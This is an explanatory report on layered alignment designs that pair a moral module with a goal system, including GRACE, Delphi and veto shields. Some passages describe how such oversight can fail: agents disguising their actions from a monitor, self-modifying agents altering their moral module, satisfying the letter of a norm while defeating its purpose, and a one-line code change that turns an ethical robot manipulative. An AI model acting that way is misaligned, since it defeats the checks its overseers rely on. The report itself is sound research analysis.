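# Layered alignment designs that pair a moral module with a separate goal system

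## What a layered design is and what a general solution would require

A layered alignment design is an AI agent in which one component judges what is morally acceptable and another pursues the agent's task. Researchers have proposed such designs for robots, for software that learns by trial and error and, more recently, for agents built on large language models. For example, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) describes a robot that has to carry a package over a narrow bridge between two shores. People walking in the area sometimes fall into the river and soon drown unless the robot rescues them. The robot can also push people in by colliding with them on the bridge. Its only assigned job is the delivery, but it ought to avoid collisions and to interrupt the delivery when somebody is drowning. The duty to avoid collisions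 conflicts with the duty to rescue when a person standing on the bridge blocks the way to a person in the water. A designer therefore has to decide whether to put the robot's regard for people in the same mechanism that steers it to the far shore or in a separate component.

### Agents, policies and rewards

In AI, an agent usually means a system that perceives its surroundings and acts on them to achieve a goal. Its policy is the rule that maps its situation to its next action. In the simplest version of the bridge example, the situation is the robot's position on a grid and the actions are moves left, right, up and down, so a policy amounts to an arrow in every square. An engineer could draw those arrows by hand, but in reinforcement learning the agent learns them by trial and error. A reward function scores each step, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that the agent collects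 as much reward as possible.

Formally, the reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to the move from state s to state s′ by action a. The agent learns to maximise the expected value of

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward for the first step, r₂ the reward for the second, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Dargasz's robot receives +1 when it reaches the delivery point and 0 for everything else, and the thesis suggests a γ of about 0.99. A delivery in 20 moves is then worth 0.99¹⁹, or roughly 0.83, while one in 40 moves is worth about 0.68. Training on this score favours the shortest route. A drowning person does not enter into the sum at all, and a rescue that doubled the length of the trip would only lower the total.

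Some agents also have a world model, an internal representation of how things are and what the agent's actions will cause. With a world model, the robot can predict that a person near the edge will end up in the river if it squeezes past. A planner, a component that works out a sequence of actions leading to a goal, can use such predictions before the robot moves. "Model-free" agents have no world model and learn a policy directly from experience, so they produce no explicit forecast for a moral component to examine.

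### Separate components or a single policy

The most direct way to make the robot take people into account is to change its reward. Dargasz gives a plausible version, which adds to the delivery reward a moral reward of −1 when the robot pushes someone into the water and +1 when it has rescued everyone. Ordinary training then yields one policy that serves both purposes. This is the opposite of a layered design, because values and goals merge in a single rule and nothing in the trained network marks which of its tendencies protect people and which deliver the package. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, call this the "flattening problem" and think most current agents have it.

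A layered design uses separate components for moral evaluation and goal pursuit, and these components exchange information. The moral module encodes values or norms and uses them to judge situations, actions or plans. It may contain strict rules, a formula for scoring outcomes, or a set of normative reasons, which are facts that count for or against an action, such as the fact that it would cause harm. The goal system determines what the agent pursues and selects actions to achieve it. It may be a planner, a trained policy or a language model. The coupling is the way the moral module's output affects what the agent does.

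Some designs fall near the blurry border between layered and merged. *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) presents its approach as an alternative to the standalone moral module. Its agents use moral rules to edit their list of planned steps while carrying it out. In the paper's example, a user sends a rescue vehicle to fetch a victim called John, and the vehicle passes near another victim, Sheila, on the way. One version of the agent scores each state by adding 100 points for every person rescued and 50 for every person aboard, then subtracting 100 for every death and further points for hazards and time. This formula gives John no priority, so the vehicle detours to Sheila and misses John's deadline. A "dutiful" version makes the detour only if it can still reach John in time. All the agents in the study share the same planner and differ only in these editing rules, so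 they still count as layered on the definition above, though their layers are only weakly separated.

### From machine ethics to language-model agents

The idea of giving a machine an explicit ethical component developed in the 2000s in machine ethics, the study of how machines should behave towards people. *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (Moor, 2007) distinguished implicit ethical agents from explicit ones. A cash machine that checks the customer's balance before paying out is an implicit ethical agent because its designers built in the right behaviour without giving it any representation of why that behaviour is right. An explicit ethical agent can identify ethical information in various situations, work out what to do, and resolve conflicts between principles. Moor considered such robots futuristic. By 2009, however, military roboticists had prototyped a component that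 sat between an armed robot's controller and its actuators and blocked any lethal action prohibited by its coded version of the laws of war.

Much of the early work was small in scale. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) found 48 systems in the literature that someone had built or described in enough detail to build. They also describe a classification from 2005 that researchers still use, in which top-down approaches start from an ethical theory, bottom-up approaches learn from data or experience, and hybrids combine the two.

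Robot experiments in the 2010s came close to the bridge example. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) describes a robot with a "consequence engine", which simulates every available action and passes the predicted outcomes to a separate safety and ethics layer. The robot normally avoided collisions, but it could choose to bump into a "human" (played by another small robot) to stop it falling into a hole. When two "humans" were in danger, it rescued at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) adds a similar "Ethical Layer" to existing robot controllers. This layer generates possible actions, predicts their outcomes, and evaluates those outcomes against ethical rules.

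Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, observe that logic-based methods used to dominate machine ethics, whereas many recent projects treat moral good as one more goal to express in a learning agent's reward function. Hybrid designs try to combine elements of both approaches. Alcaraz (2026), in the thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, compares one such design to Pinocchio, who will do anything that brings a reward, and Jiminy Cricket, who advises him on right and wrong. Pinocchio corresponds to a learning agent, and Jiminy Cricket to a reasoning system that weighs the arguments of several stakeholders.

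Language models brought more proposals. *Conceptual Framework for Autonomous Cognitive Entities* (Shapiro, Li and colleagues, 2023) stacks six layers, with an "Aspirational Layer" at the top that sets the moral direction and a layer at the bottom that executes tasks. *Personalized Constitutionally-Aligned Agentic Superego* (Watson, Amer and colleagues, 2025) adds a "superego" that checks another agent's plans against user-selected rule sets and a universal ethical minimum. *NAEL* (2025) also puts ethical reasoning and action selection in different layers. Jahn and colleagues' architecture, GRACE, has a third part, a guard that checks whether the chosen action complies with the moral module's verdict.

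### Four couplings

A moral module that only produces verdicts changes nothing. What the robot does on the bridge depends on how those verdicts reach the goal system, and the proposals fall into four broad groups:

- The moral verdict can form part of the objective. The goal system then pursues a moral score alongside its task score. It may combine them in a weighted sum, which multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results, or under lexicographic priority, which satisfies the higher-ranked objective first and lets the lower one decide only among the options that remain.
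- The moral module can act as a veto. A veto layer, which reinforcement-learning researchers call a shield, blocks or replaces any action that the module judges impermissible. The robot may still have a policy that favours pushing past a pedestrian, but the push never reaches its wheels.
- The module can supply a training signal. It judges the agent's behaviour during learning, and its verdicts become rewards or penalties that shape the policy. Afterwards the robot may cross the bridge without consulting the module at all.
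- In an agent built from language models, the module can be a reviewer. It reads a proposed plan before execution and then approves it, revises it, blocks it or asks the user.

Real systems mix these. Alcaraz describes an earlier framework, AJAR, in which a judging component evaluates the agent's conduct against a moral value, converts the judgement into a number and combines it with the task reward. The number is both a training signal and part of the objective. Dargasz, who later tested the bridge robot in simulation, assigns different methods to different duties. The duty not to push people is a prohibition, and a shield can enforce it. The duty to rescue someone needs its own trained policy, because it requires the robot to do something it otherwise would not do, and blocking bad moves one at a time would not get the robot into the water.

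### What separation is supposed to offer

Advocates of layered designs say that people can inspect them. If a delivery robot abandons its delivery, a moral module that works with explicit reasons can show that it registered a drowning person and derived a duty to rescue. Knoks and Slavkovik point out that an agent trained on human feedback alone can offer only the uninformative justification that it maximised its reward. Shapiro and colleagues expect a similar gain from their layers because people can see the communication between them. An explicit record also gives affected people something to contest. Jahn and colleagues object that merged designs give people nowhere to intervene in this way, and they want an outside adviser, such as a user or an expert committee, to be able to tell the module that an action was wrong and why. So far these are mostly claims about architecture. Jahn and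 colleagues illustrate theirs with worked scenarios from an imagined AI therapist, and systematic measurement is still to come.

A second attraction is that designers can update the moral part without rebuilding the whole agent. Suppose the bridge robot has never learned that a person in the water is a reason to stop. In Dargasz's scheme, a "moral judge" tells the robot afterward that it missed this reason, and the module adds it to its stock. But anyone with access to the module can invert it as easily as correct it, as an experiment by Vanderelst and Winfield showed. A humanoid robot watched a second robot, standing in for a human, choose between a winning and a losing button. The first robot ranked its own options by how well the "human" would fare, and it pointed out the right button when the "human" headed for the wrong one. Changing a single line of code, so that it ranked options by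 its own outcome, made it rush to the winning button itself. Putting a minus sign in front of the human's outcome made it steer the "human" to the wrong button. Neither change altered the components that generated and predicted actions. Vanderelst and Winfield take this as a reason for legal safeguards in addition to engineering ones.

Separation should also make moral modules reusable. Watson and colleagues compare two ways to build a superego. One is to train moral oversight into the model itself, which may make oversight simpler at run time but takes a lot of data and computing power. The other, which they chose, is to run an external module alongside potentially any language model, with no retraining. They concede that this adds overhead, and that the module must remain capable enough to detect when the agent disguises what it is doing. Critics object most strongly to the idea of reuse,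 arguing that friendliness cannot be added to a goal system that already exists.

### Five tests for a general solution

Proposals in this field differ a good deal in ambition. Moor would have been satisfied with robots that make good ethical decisions in a limited set of situations, such as distributing aid after a hurricane, and a design that achieves only this can be well worth having. Jahn and colleagues aim higher and intend their architecture for "AI agents of virtually any design". A general solution to alignment would have to meet an even higher standard. The five tests below are a working version of that standard, written for this report rather than taken from the work cited above.

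1. It works for any goal system and any domain. The same approach should serve a hand-written planner, a learned policy and a language model, in therapy as well as in parcel delivery. A module that can only judge predicted outcomes, for instance, has nothing to work on in an agent that makes no predictions.
2. It holds up in new situations. Dargasz's notion of "moral robustness" captures part of this: morally significant changes in behaviour should be in proportion to morally significant changes in the circumstances. The colour of a swimmer's coat should make no difference to the robot. A child drifting away on a raft should, even if nobody foresaw rafts when they wrote the module.
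3. It survives growth in capability. A better planner finds more ways to reach its goal, and some of them may satisfy the wording of a norm while defeating its purpose. Alcaraz studies a problem of this kind under the name "norm avoidance".
4. It withstands learning and self-change. A goal system that keeps learning may come to represent the world in terms that its moral module does not recognise. An agent that can rewrite its own software may also alter the module, or the coupling, in the course of some other improvement.
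5. It leaves the agent useful. A robot that never sets out will not push anybody off the bridge, but it will not deliver the package either, and it will be no help to anyone in the river. Any claim of safety for a layered design therefore has to come with an account of how much of the original task the agent still completes.

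## How a moral module reaches a verdict

A moral module turns a description of a situation into a judgement that the rest of the agent can use. In the bridge example, the description might be that one person is drowning and another is standing in the way, and the judgement might be that the robot must attempt the rescue. Some modules reason with explicit rules. Others are neural networks trained on many human judgements, or language models that read a written set of principles. The choice of method affects whose morality the agent follows, what happens when people disagree about it, and how the agent handles cases that nobody foresaw.

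### GRACE and the flattening problem

GRACE, short for Governor for Reason-Aligned ContainmEnt, reasons with explicit rules. Jahn and colleagues designed it as a remedy for the flattening problem. They argue that a merged policy leaves affected people with nowhere to intervene and that nobody can see the grounds for its decisions. They add that norms that are only implicit in the policy tend to fail in unfamiliar situations, and that anyone who wants to verify the agent has to examine the whole policy at once. Their philosophical argument is that a merged policy puts several kinds of "ought" on one scale, including instrumental, prudential, moral and legal ones, even though it is doubtful that a single decision procedure can unify them.

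Most of these faults follow fairly directly from the lack of a separate moral component. The claim about unfamiliar situations is empirical, however, and the paper offers no experiment to support it. Explicit rules can also fail in a new setting, either because they leave something out or because the software that supplies the facts misreads the scene.

GRACE replaces the single policy with three steps:

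Φ = MM(o)

a′ = DMM(Φ, o)

a = Guard(a′, Φ, o)

The Moral Module (MM) takes the current observation o and outputs Φ, a set of permitted types of action, such as "protect the patient's data" or "report a risk of harm". The Decision-Making Module (DMM), which contains the original agent, proposes a concrete action a′ that serves the agent's goal and fits Φ. The Guard then checks the proposal and either lets it through or sends it back. The Moral Module outputs types of action because moral reasons usually apply to actions under a general description. For example, people have reasons to respect privacy, but none to generate one particular string of words. Deciding whether a given string of words respects privacy is a separate, hard problem.

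Jahn and colleagues call the outside adviser the Moral Advisor. Its advice always states the action the agent took, the type of action it should have taken, and the reason. The Moral Module compares this advice with the set Φ it had issued. If Φ did not include the recommended type, the Moral Module's rules need changing. Otherwise the fault lies with the Decision-Making Module, and with the Guard for failing to stop the action.

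### Default logic

The Moral Module uses default logic, a formal system for conclusions that normally hold but can have exceptions. The computer scientist Raymond Reiter devised the original system, and the philosopher John Horty developed it into an account of how reasons support actions (Thomason 2012, a review of Horty's book *Reasons as Defaults*). Horty's lecture notes *Developing Default Logic as a Theory of Reasons* use the standard example of a bird called Tweety. Birds normally fly, so Tweety's being a bird is a reason to conclude that Tweety flies. If Tweety is also a penguin, a stronger rule supports the opposite conclusion. Ordinary logic would produce a contradiction from "all birds fly" and "penguins are birds that do not fly". In default logic, the stronger rule overrides the weaker one for penguins, and the weaker one still applies to other birds.

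A default theory has three parts, ⟨W, D, <⟩. W contains the known facts. D contains default rules of the form X → Y, in which X is a reason for Y. The priority order < ranks rules by strength, so δ < δ′ means that rule δ′ is stronger than rule δ. Some pairs of rules may be unranked.

To find out what follows from such a theory, one considers each possible "scenario", meaning a set S of rules that the reasoner might accept, and applies three tests to every rule:

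- A rule is triggered if the facts, together with the conclusions of the rules in S, imply its premise.
- It is conflicted if the facts and those conclusions imply the opposite of its own conclusion.
- It is defeated if some triggered rule has higher priority and a conclusion that, given the facts, rules out its own.

A rule is binding in a scenario S if it is triggered, not conflicted and not defeated. S is "proper" if it contains exactly the rules that are binding in it. The conclusions of the rules in a proper scenario are the agent's obligations.

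*Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024), the forerunner of GRACE, applies this to the bridge. Rule δ₁ requires the robot to wait if a person is on the bridge, and rule δ₂ requires a rescue if a person is drowning. Rule δ₂ has priority (δ₁ < δ₂). When both conditions hold and the robot cannot both wait and attempt the rescue, there are four scenarios to test. The empty scenario fails because it omits δ₂, which is binding. The scenario {δ₁} fails because δ₂ defeats δ₁, and {δ₁, δ₂} fails because it produces a contradiction. Only {δ₂} passes, so the robot must attempt the rescue.

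If the robot has not yet learned a priority between the rules, {δ₁} and {δ₂} are both proper scenarios. Logicians call a similar case the Nixon Diamond. Richard Nixon was a Quaker, which suggests he was a pacifist, and a Republican, which suggests he was not. Horty lists several ways to proceed. A reasoner can pick one proper scenario arbitrarily, accept as an "ought" whatever follows from at least one proper scenario (which may yield incompatible duties), or accept only what follows from all of them. Baum and colleagues have the robot choose a proper scenario at random and follow every rule in it.

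Horty also points out that some default theories have no proper scenario, and that a rule such as "A is a reason for A" can appear to justify itself. Neither problem arises on the bridge, where every premise is a fact about the situation and every conclusion is a type of action, so no rule's conclusion can serve as a premise.

### The therapy assistant

The imagined therapist in GRACE's worked scenarios is a language model called TherapAI. Its rules are templates that the module fills in during a conversation. In case 2 (case 1 only introduces the assistant) it starts with two:

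- δ₁: if X is privacy-sensitive data, protect X.
- δ₂: if the patient explicitly expresses the wish X, follow X.

The second has priority over the first. For instance, if a patient asked the assistant to send a diagnosis to a relative, the assistant would send it.

In case 3, a patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The message reveals where the patient will be, so it triggers δ₁, and the Moral Module outputs only a requirement to protect that location. The assistant cannot alert anyone effectively without disclosing the location, so it does nothing. A Moral Advisor then objects that the assistant should have reported the danger because the harm was foreseeable. The module adds a third rule, δ₃, which requires the assistant to report a foreseeable risk of harm, and ranks it above δ₁. If the same message arrived again, δ₃ would defeat δ₁ and the assistant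 would have to report.

In Case 4, the same message comes with a plea not to intervene, which triggers all three rules. Reporting conflicts with protecting the location, and δ₃ defeats δ₁ as before. But reporting also conflicts with the patient's wish, and nobody has ranked δ₂ against δ₃. This leaves two proper scenarios, so the module outputs both "follow the wish" and "report the risk" as permitted.

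The choice now passes to the Decision-Making Module, which may consider how real the danger is, whether an intervention would succeed, and how each option affects its own objective. Jahn and colleagues regard this as a sensible use of the underlying model's broader abilities, and a language model may well be better than a short list of rules at estimating whether a patient will act on a threat. But the goal system now also decides whether a wish to be left alone outweighs a threat to life, which is a moral question. In case 5, the assistant decides to call for help because this fits its goal of providing appropriate therapy. An assistant built to keep patients talking might have respected the wish instead. The 2024 version chose at random, which few people would want here, but it kept the goal system out of the decision.

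In Case 5, the assistant proposes to call a number, and the Guard checks whether the call would really report the risk. The Guard can reject the call if, for example, the number does not belong to an emergency service.

The example exposes two gaps in the logic that the paper does not discuss. In case 4, δ₃ defeats the privacy rule whichever option the assistant chooses, because defeat depends on which rules are triggered, not on which one the agent follows. An assistant that respected the patient's wish could therefore pass the location to an advertiser without breaking any rule in force. The second gap comes from the form of the output. The Guard accepts an action that fits any one of the permitted types, which works when the types are alternatives. If two compatible duties apply at once, such as keeping a diagnosis private and avoiding a painful subject, an action that fulfilled only one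 of them would pass. Baum and colleagues avoided this in the earlier version by requiring the action to meet every obligation in the chosen scenario. Both gaps look fixable, but they show that explicit rules need testing as much as trained networks do.

### Which parts of GRACE exist

Jahn and colleagues specify the form of the rules, the information that passes between the modules, and the format of the advice. Baum and colleagues had already written the learning procedure as an algorithm, assuming that the robot is told in advance which first steps belong to each type of action. Several other parts remain open, including the logical language for describing types of action and a method for automatically generating the Guard's checks from those descriptions.

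The step from raw observation to moral fact is also mostly a placeholder. In the bridge example, the simulation can supply the fact that someone is drowning. TherapAI has to infer from a typed message that the patient has revealed a location and is at risk. *Neuro-Symbolic Models of Human Moral Judgment* identifies this as a general weakness of symbolic models of moral thought, which are easy to interpret but need a formal description of the problem and cannot process ordinary language. If the component that reads the message misses the threat of self-harm, the verdict can be wrong even if every later inference is valid.

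The therapy cases are thought experiments. The design has two proof-of-concept implementations, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models, and a full version is in development. The planned evaluation will measure how much the moral guidance reduces performance and adds computing time, how reliably the agent keeps to its norms, and whether real human overseers can teach it. The abstract of Jahn and colleagues' July 2026 version mentions "statistical guarantees of alignment", but these are still a goal of the design.

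### Delphi and learned moral judgement

A module trained on human judgements can accept ordinary language directly. The best-known one is Delphi, which researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021. A user types in a situation, and Delphi outputs a class (positive, negative or a matter of individual discretion) and a short phrase. "Killing a bear" is wrong, killing one to save a child is okay, and killing one to please a child is wrong again. Nobody wrote a rule about bears. The developers took a language model with 11 billion parameters, already tuned for common-sense questions, and trained it on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations compiled from existing datasets. Members of the public had sent it over four million queries by the time of a later version of the first paper, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*

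The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), gives two reasons for learning from examples. AI systems had struggled to apply abstract principles to messy situations, and using many other people's judgements leaves less room for the researchers' own values. The paper traces the idea to the philosopher John Rawls, who in 1951 proposed looking for common patterns in many people's verdicts on many cases.

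Delphi matched the human label on 92.8% of situations from the same collection that it had not seen in training. GPT-4 matched it on 79.5%, but that model is now several generations old, so the comparison no longer shows that language models need special training on moral judgments. In a more informative test of context, the researchers wrote 259 situations in which added details made a simple action better or worse. Delphi's verdict always moved in the same direction as people's, but agreement fell to 74.5% when the size of the shift also counted.

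Such agreement does not show which principle, if any, a system has learned. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code? (2022)* points out that a utilitarian, who judges actions by their consequences, and a deontologist, who judges them by duties, would both say that killing four people is worse than killing one. They disagree about whether killing the one could ever be acceptable.

Delphi also reproduces the outlook of the people who supplied its data, mostly educated white Americans working online. It calls eating with the left hand in India normal, although people there consider it unclean. To measure social bias, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 human rights with 213 social groups, in statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi denied the right in 1.3% of cases overall and in about 6% of those about socioeconomic status. The error rate fell to 0.2% when the statements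 used "should", so some of the errors may come from confusing how the world is with how people think it ought to be.

The developers tried two remedies. They collected corrected answers to queries from the public demonstration, many of them about race and gender, and retrained the model on them, which roughly halved the bias. They also built a hybrid that adds explicit rules. It splits a situation into parts, rewords it in several ways and collects Delphi's verdict on each version. It then adds verdicts from ten principles, such as "do not kill", taken from the philosopher Bernard Gert. Some of these verdicts contradict each other, so a solver looks for the most consistent combination, which determines the final judgement. The hybrid gives a negative judgement on "mass genocide for greater good", and a user can trace which parts of the sentence and which principles produced it. Accuracy rose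 by 3.7% on such provocative queries and fell by 2.0% on ordinary ones. Because the researchers now choose the principles, the hybrid loses some of the neutrality that had made learning from examples attractive.

### Written principles

Many newer designs replace both the logic and the special training data with a general language model and a document. The superego of Watson and colleagues, which uses rule sets selected by the user, is one example. Such designs need no separate step to convert a message into formal facts, and anyone who can write can amend the document. The morality comes from both the model and whoever drafts or selects the text. A principle such as "respect the patient's wishes" does not settle what to do when a patient in danger wishes to be left alone, so the model has to decide whether the patient's wishes or safety takes priority, based on what it learned in training.

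Jahn and colleagues make a related complaint about Constitutional AI, a method that trains a model with the help of written principles. They call it promising but object that the reasoning from principle to verdict happens inside a black box. A language model can be asked to explain its verdict, but the explanation is another output of the same network and may not match the process that led to the verdict. In GRACE, the chain of triggered and defeated rules is the process that leads to the verdict. This is an advantage when the rules are adequate, but the language model is more likely to reach the right verdict when they are not.

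### Disagreement and moral uncertainty

A moral module has to handle both moral disagreement between people and a single person's uncertainty about morality. GRACE does not assume that there is one correct moral theory, and different communities could give it different reasons. Within any one agent, though, the Moral Advisor has the final say, so the disagreement becomes one about who appoints the advisor.

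Advisors may also contradict each other. Suppose that one tells the bridge robot to put rescuing above waiting, and another later criticises it for doing so. Baum and colleagues' algorithm would record both priorities. Each rule would then defeat the other, so neither would bind the robot. Baum and colleagues recognise that human feedback can be inconsistent and leave the problem to future work. For a first implementation, they plan to use an automated judge with a consistent set of rules.

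*A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents (2017)* criticised earlier logic-based modules because programmers had to supply every rule in advance, the agent could not learn new ones, and the logic left no room for ethical uncertainty. GRACE's feedback procedure addresses the first two problems but still leaves no room for uncertainty, because one rule either outranks another or does not. The module treats two unranked rules the same way whether they are equally strong, nobody has compared them yet, or the advisor is 90% sure which should outrank the other.

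Delphi is no better at showing how much people disagree. Its "discretionary" class covers matters of personal choice, not matters on which people are bitterly divided. For everything else it outputs one verdict, and a user cannot tell whether nearly everyone would share it or barely half. A language model working from a written document can at least describe the competing views, but the agent still needs a single answer. If the document doesn't set out how to reach one, the answer comes from the model.

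### New cases

Jahn and colleagues expect reasons to carry over well from one setting to another. Harm counts against an action in therapy just as it does in transport, and a new setting mostly adds exceptions. This is plausible when the module already has the relevant reasons, but it discovers a missing reason only when someone complains. In case 3, the complaint comes after a patient has gone to the park without help. A designer could run the agent through simulated conversations first, but somebody would still have to think of the right ones.

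Each correction also has to generalise properly. Thomason asks how anyone learns default rules, and in particular how to tell evidence that a rule is wrong from an exception to it. GRACE avoids much of this difficulty because the advisor states the reason. But the published update only adds rules and priorities, with no step for deleting a bad rule. The advisor must also always name something the agent should have done, and so has no direct way to say that a supposed reason is not a reason at all.

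The priorities can also overreach. If an advisor criticises the assistant for respecting the patient's plea in case 4, the module would then rank reporting harm above following wishes in general. The assistant might then be obliged to report a patient who mentioned a plan to drink too much at a wedding and asked it to keep quiet. Horty's fuller theory has tools for such cases. Dargasz explains that priorities can themselves depend on reasons, so the gravity of a harm could decide whether reporting it outranks following a wish. Another rule could exclude a reason altogether, such as a wish made in an acute crisis. GRACE, as published, uses a fixed order of priorities.

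Delphi has the opposite problem, because it produces a verdict on anything. An article from the Carnegie Council reports that Delphi judged it okay to spend $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children but wasteful to spend $15 billion. Its answers didn't indicate that such sums were far outside the everyday situations in its training data. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes the developers as admitting that Delphi also struggles with potentially unlawful acts, such as running a red light because one is in a hurry. A default rule with a stronger rule for emergencies would handle this example easily if someone had written both.

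### The objection to encoding values

van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, doubt that designers should rely on encoded values at all. They are concerned with robots that go on learning after deployment, in ways that nobody can fully predict. Any attempt to give such a robot a moral framework, they argue, meets four difficulties. Someone has to choose the framework, and not everyone can take part. A short list of values leaves a lot to interpretation, while a long one contains conflicts. Values change over time. And engineers may be unable to capture the full complexity of values, with all their background assumptions and exceptions.

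They conclude that full alignment is impossible and that misaligned behaviour will keep occurring. They also reject aiming for the closest possible alignment, since a robot that shares nearly all of our values might still learn to do something intolerable. Instead, they ask when the remaining risk is acceptable. It has to be limited and justifiable to those who bear it, and the assessment has to remain open to change. They compare this to a playground, where children will fall, so the builders keep the heights low and the ground soft. They propose introducing robots in stages and making their behaviour predictable enough for people to arrange safeguards around them, as people do with animals that do not share their values.

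Jahn and colleagues, whose architecture van Lier and colleagues do not discuss, partly answer this. Their module does not need a complete framework at the start because an advisor can revise it case by case. This helps with changing values and exceptions the designers missed. Default logic also handles conflicting values better than a rigid code does, because it can keep both rules and rank them where they conflict. But this does not settle who has the authority to revise the module. Revisions also tend to come after the harm, and van Lier and colleagues point out that a catastrophic or irreversible harm does not become acceptable just because it is unlikely.

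The disagreement is narrower than it first appears, because the framework that van Lier and colleagues propose also needs something that does much of what a moral module does. In its later stages, the people in an organisation that uses the robot agree on an "authorized envelope" of behaviours that it may learn, and the same envelope applies when the robot moves into private homes. Something in or around the robot has to represent that envelope and apply it to new behaviour. Their argument is therefore mainly against relying on a moral module alone. An imperfect module can still be worth having as one safeguard among several, as long as its errors are rare and mild enough for the others to contain. Nobody has yet measured how often such errors occur in GRACE.

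## Matching moral categories to the agent's actions

A verdict from GRACE's Moral Module, such as "protect the patient's data", is a type of action, so some part of the agent has to identify which concrete acts belong to it. The same operation, such as dialling a number, may respect a patient's privacy on one occasion and violate it on another.

### Operations, courses of action and types

Jahn and colleagues describe what an agent does at three levels. A primitive action is a single operation the agent can carry out directly, such as dialling a number. A macro action is an extended course of action, written as an alternating sequence of states and operations, s₀a₁s₁a₂…, so it includes the effects of the operations. A macro action type is a category of macro actions, such as "report the risk of harm". Formally, a type is a test φ that each macro action either passes or fails. Jahn and colleagues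 want to write these tests in a temporal logic, a formal language with terms for "always", "until" and "eventually".

Jahn and colleagues illustrate the gap between operations and types with the philosopher Donald Davidson's point that a single movement can be at once moving a finger, pulling a trigger and committing murder. The last two descriptions depend largely on facts outside the movement. It is pulling a trigger because the finger is on a gun, a killing because somebody dies, and murder rather than an accident partly because of what the person intended.

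The therapy assistant's phone call can also be described in several ways, as a call to a certain number, a report of a patient's danger, a disclosure of the patient's location and a refusal of the patient's plea to be left alone. To recognise it as a report, a checker needs information about who answers that number. Other categories require even more. Whether the assistant has deliberately misled a patient depends on why it chose its words, which the checker can't infer from the words or the state of the world.

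### When an act accords with a type

Jahn and colleagues write a ⊨ₛ φ for "action a, taken in state s, accords with type φ". But φ is a test of a whole course of action, while a is a single step, and the Guard has to decide before the rest of the course has happened. If the agent's world were fully predictable, the Guard could simulate what follows and apply the test to the result. But a call to the emergency services, for example, may reach a dispatcher or go unanswered. Jahn and colleagues acknowledge that uncertainty makes the relation hard to decide and leave its definition open.

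A strict definition would require every course of events that could follow an action to pass the test. No step towards the river would then count as part of a rescue, because the swimmer might go under before the robot arrived. A lenient definition would require at least one possible course to pass, so walking away from the river would qualify if the robot could still turn back in time. A probability threshold is the natural compromise. Jahn and colleagues let the goal system estimate how likely an action is to turn out to be of a permitted type, and they expect the Guard's own check to be "probabilistic at best" in some settings.

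Thresholds can also fail, because small risks accumulate. Suppose the Guard passes any message with at most a 1% chance of revealing a patient's secret. If the risks are independent, the chance that a conversation of 100 such messages reveals it could be as high as 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The Guard would need to limit the risk of the whole conversation as well as the risk of each message.

Duties to achieve something are harder to check step by step than prohibitions. An agent breaks a rule against disclosing the patient's location at an identifiable step, which the Guard can block. But it doesn't break a duty to report a danger eventually at any particular step, since it can always report later, so a step-by-step check could approve one delay after another. Computer scientists call the prohibition a safety property and the duty a liveness property, and Jahn and colleagues expect their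 logical notation to distinguish the two. A deadline would let the Guard enforce the duty, but someone would have to decide how long a patient in danger can wait.

A designer could also require only an attempt, as the bridge robot's rescue rule does. A robot that tries and fails because the current is too strong then has not violated its duty. But a checker can distinguish a real attempt from a pretended one only if it has information about what the agent expects its steps to achieve.

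### The conscience calculator

Sweeney, a researcher trained in ceramic engineering who posts online as sweenesm, proposed the "conscience calculator" in 2024. It would do much of this matching with a long list and some arithmetic. Sweeney had been working on an "ethics calculator" to estimate how much value an action would create or destroy. If an AI relied on that calculator alone, a large enough benefit could justify anything, including torturing one person to bring enough happy people into existence. Sweeney therefore proposed a conscience that would limit how an AI pursues its goals, whatever they are.

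The AI thinks of several paths to its goal and works out which breaches of conscience each would involve. It then takes a path with no significant risk of a breach. If every path carries such a risk, it takes the one whose breaches have the lowest total weight.

By September 2024 the list had 76 breaches. Fifteen were on the upper level, including intentional killing, torture, child abuse, and failing to save someone nearby when this would take little sacrifice. Another 56 were on the lower level, including lying, stealing, wasting resources, and setting a bad example. The remaining five counted for almost nothing. The upper level has lexicographic priority over the lower, so it would be better to lie for the rest of one's life than to commit one murder. Numerical weights decide between breaches on the same level.

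Some breaches are hard to assign to a level. For example, causing major pain is on the upper level and causing minor pain is on the lower, but people may be unsure where minor pain becomes major. Sweeney suggests splitting a breach's weight between the levels according to our confidence. If we are 55% confident that an hour of a certain pain counts as major, 55% of its weight goes to the upper level and 45% to the lower. This is meant to blur the boundary, but it fails because the upper level has strict priority. Even if we were only 1% confident that a milder pain is major, 1% of its weight would go to the upper level, where it would outrank any amount of theft.

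A later instalment gives a formula for the weight of violating someone's right to life:

w = 1,000,000 × (1 − hc) / (1 + 9,999h)

Here h measures how far the person is already in harm's way, from 0 to 1, and c is the person's share of responsibility for being there. Letting a typical person die has a weight of 1. Killing someone in no danger (h = 0) has a weight of 1,000,000, while killing someone fully in harm's way through no fault of their own (h = 1, c = 0) has a weight of 100. For people who endanger others, Sweeney sets h and c according to how much they are to blame. The weight then falls to about 3 for extreme negligence, 0.01 for bad intent on the spur of the moment and 0.001 for premeditated harm. These figures come from Sweeney's intuitions about how many innocent people one might let die before killing the person responsible.

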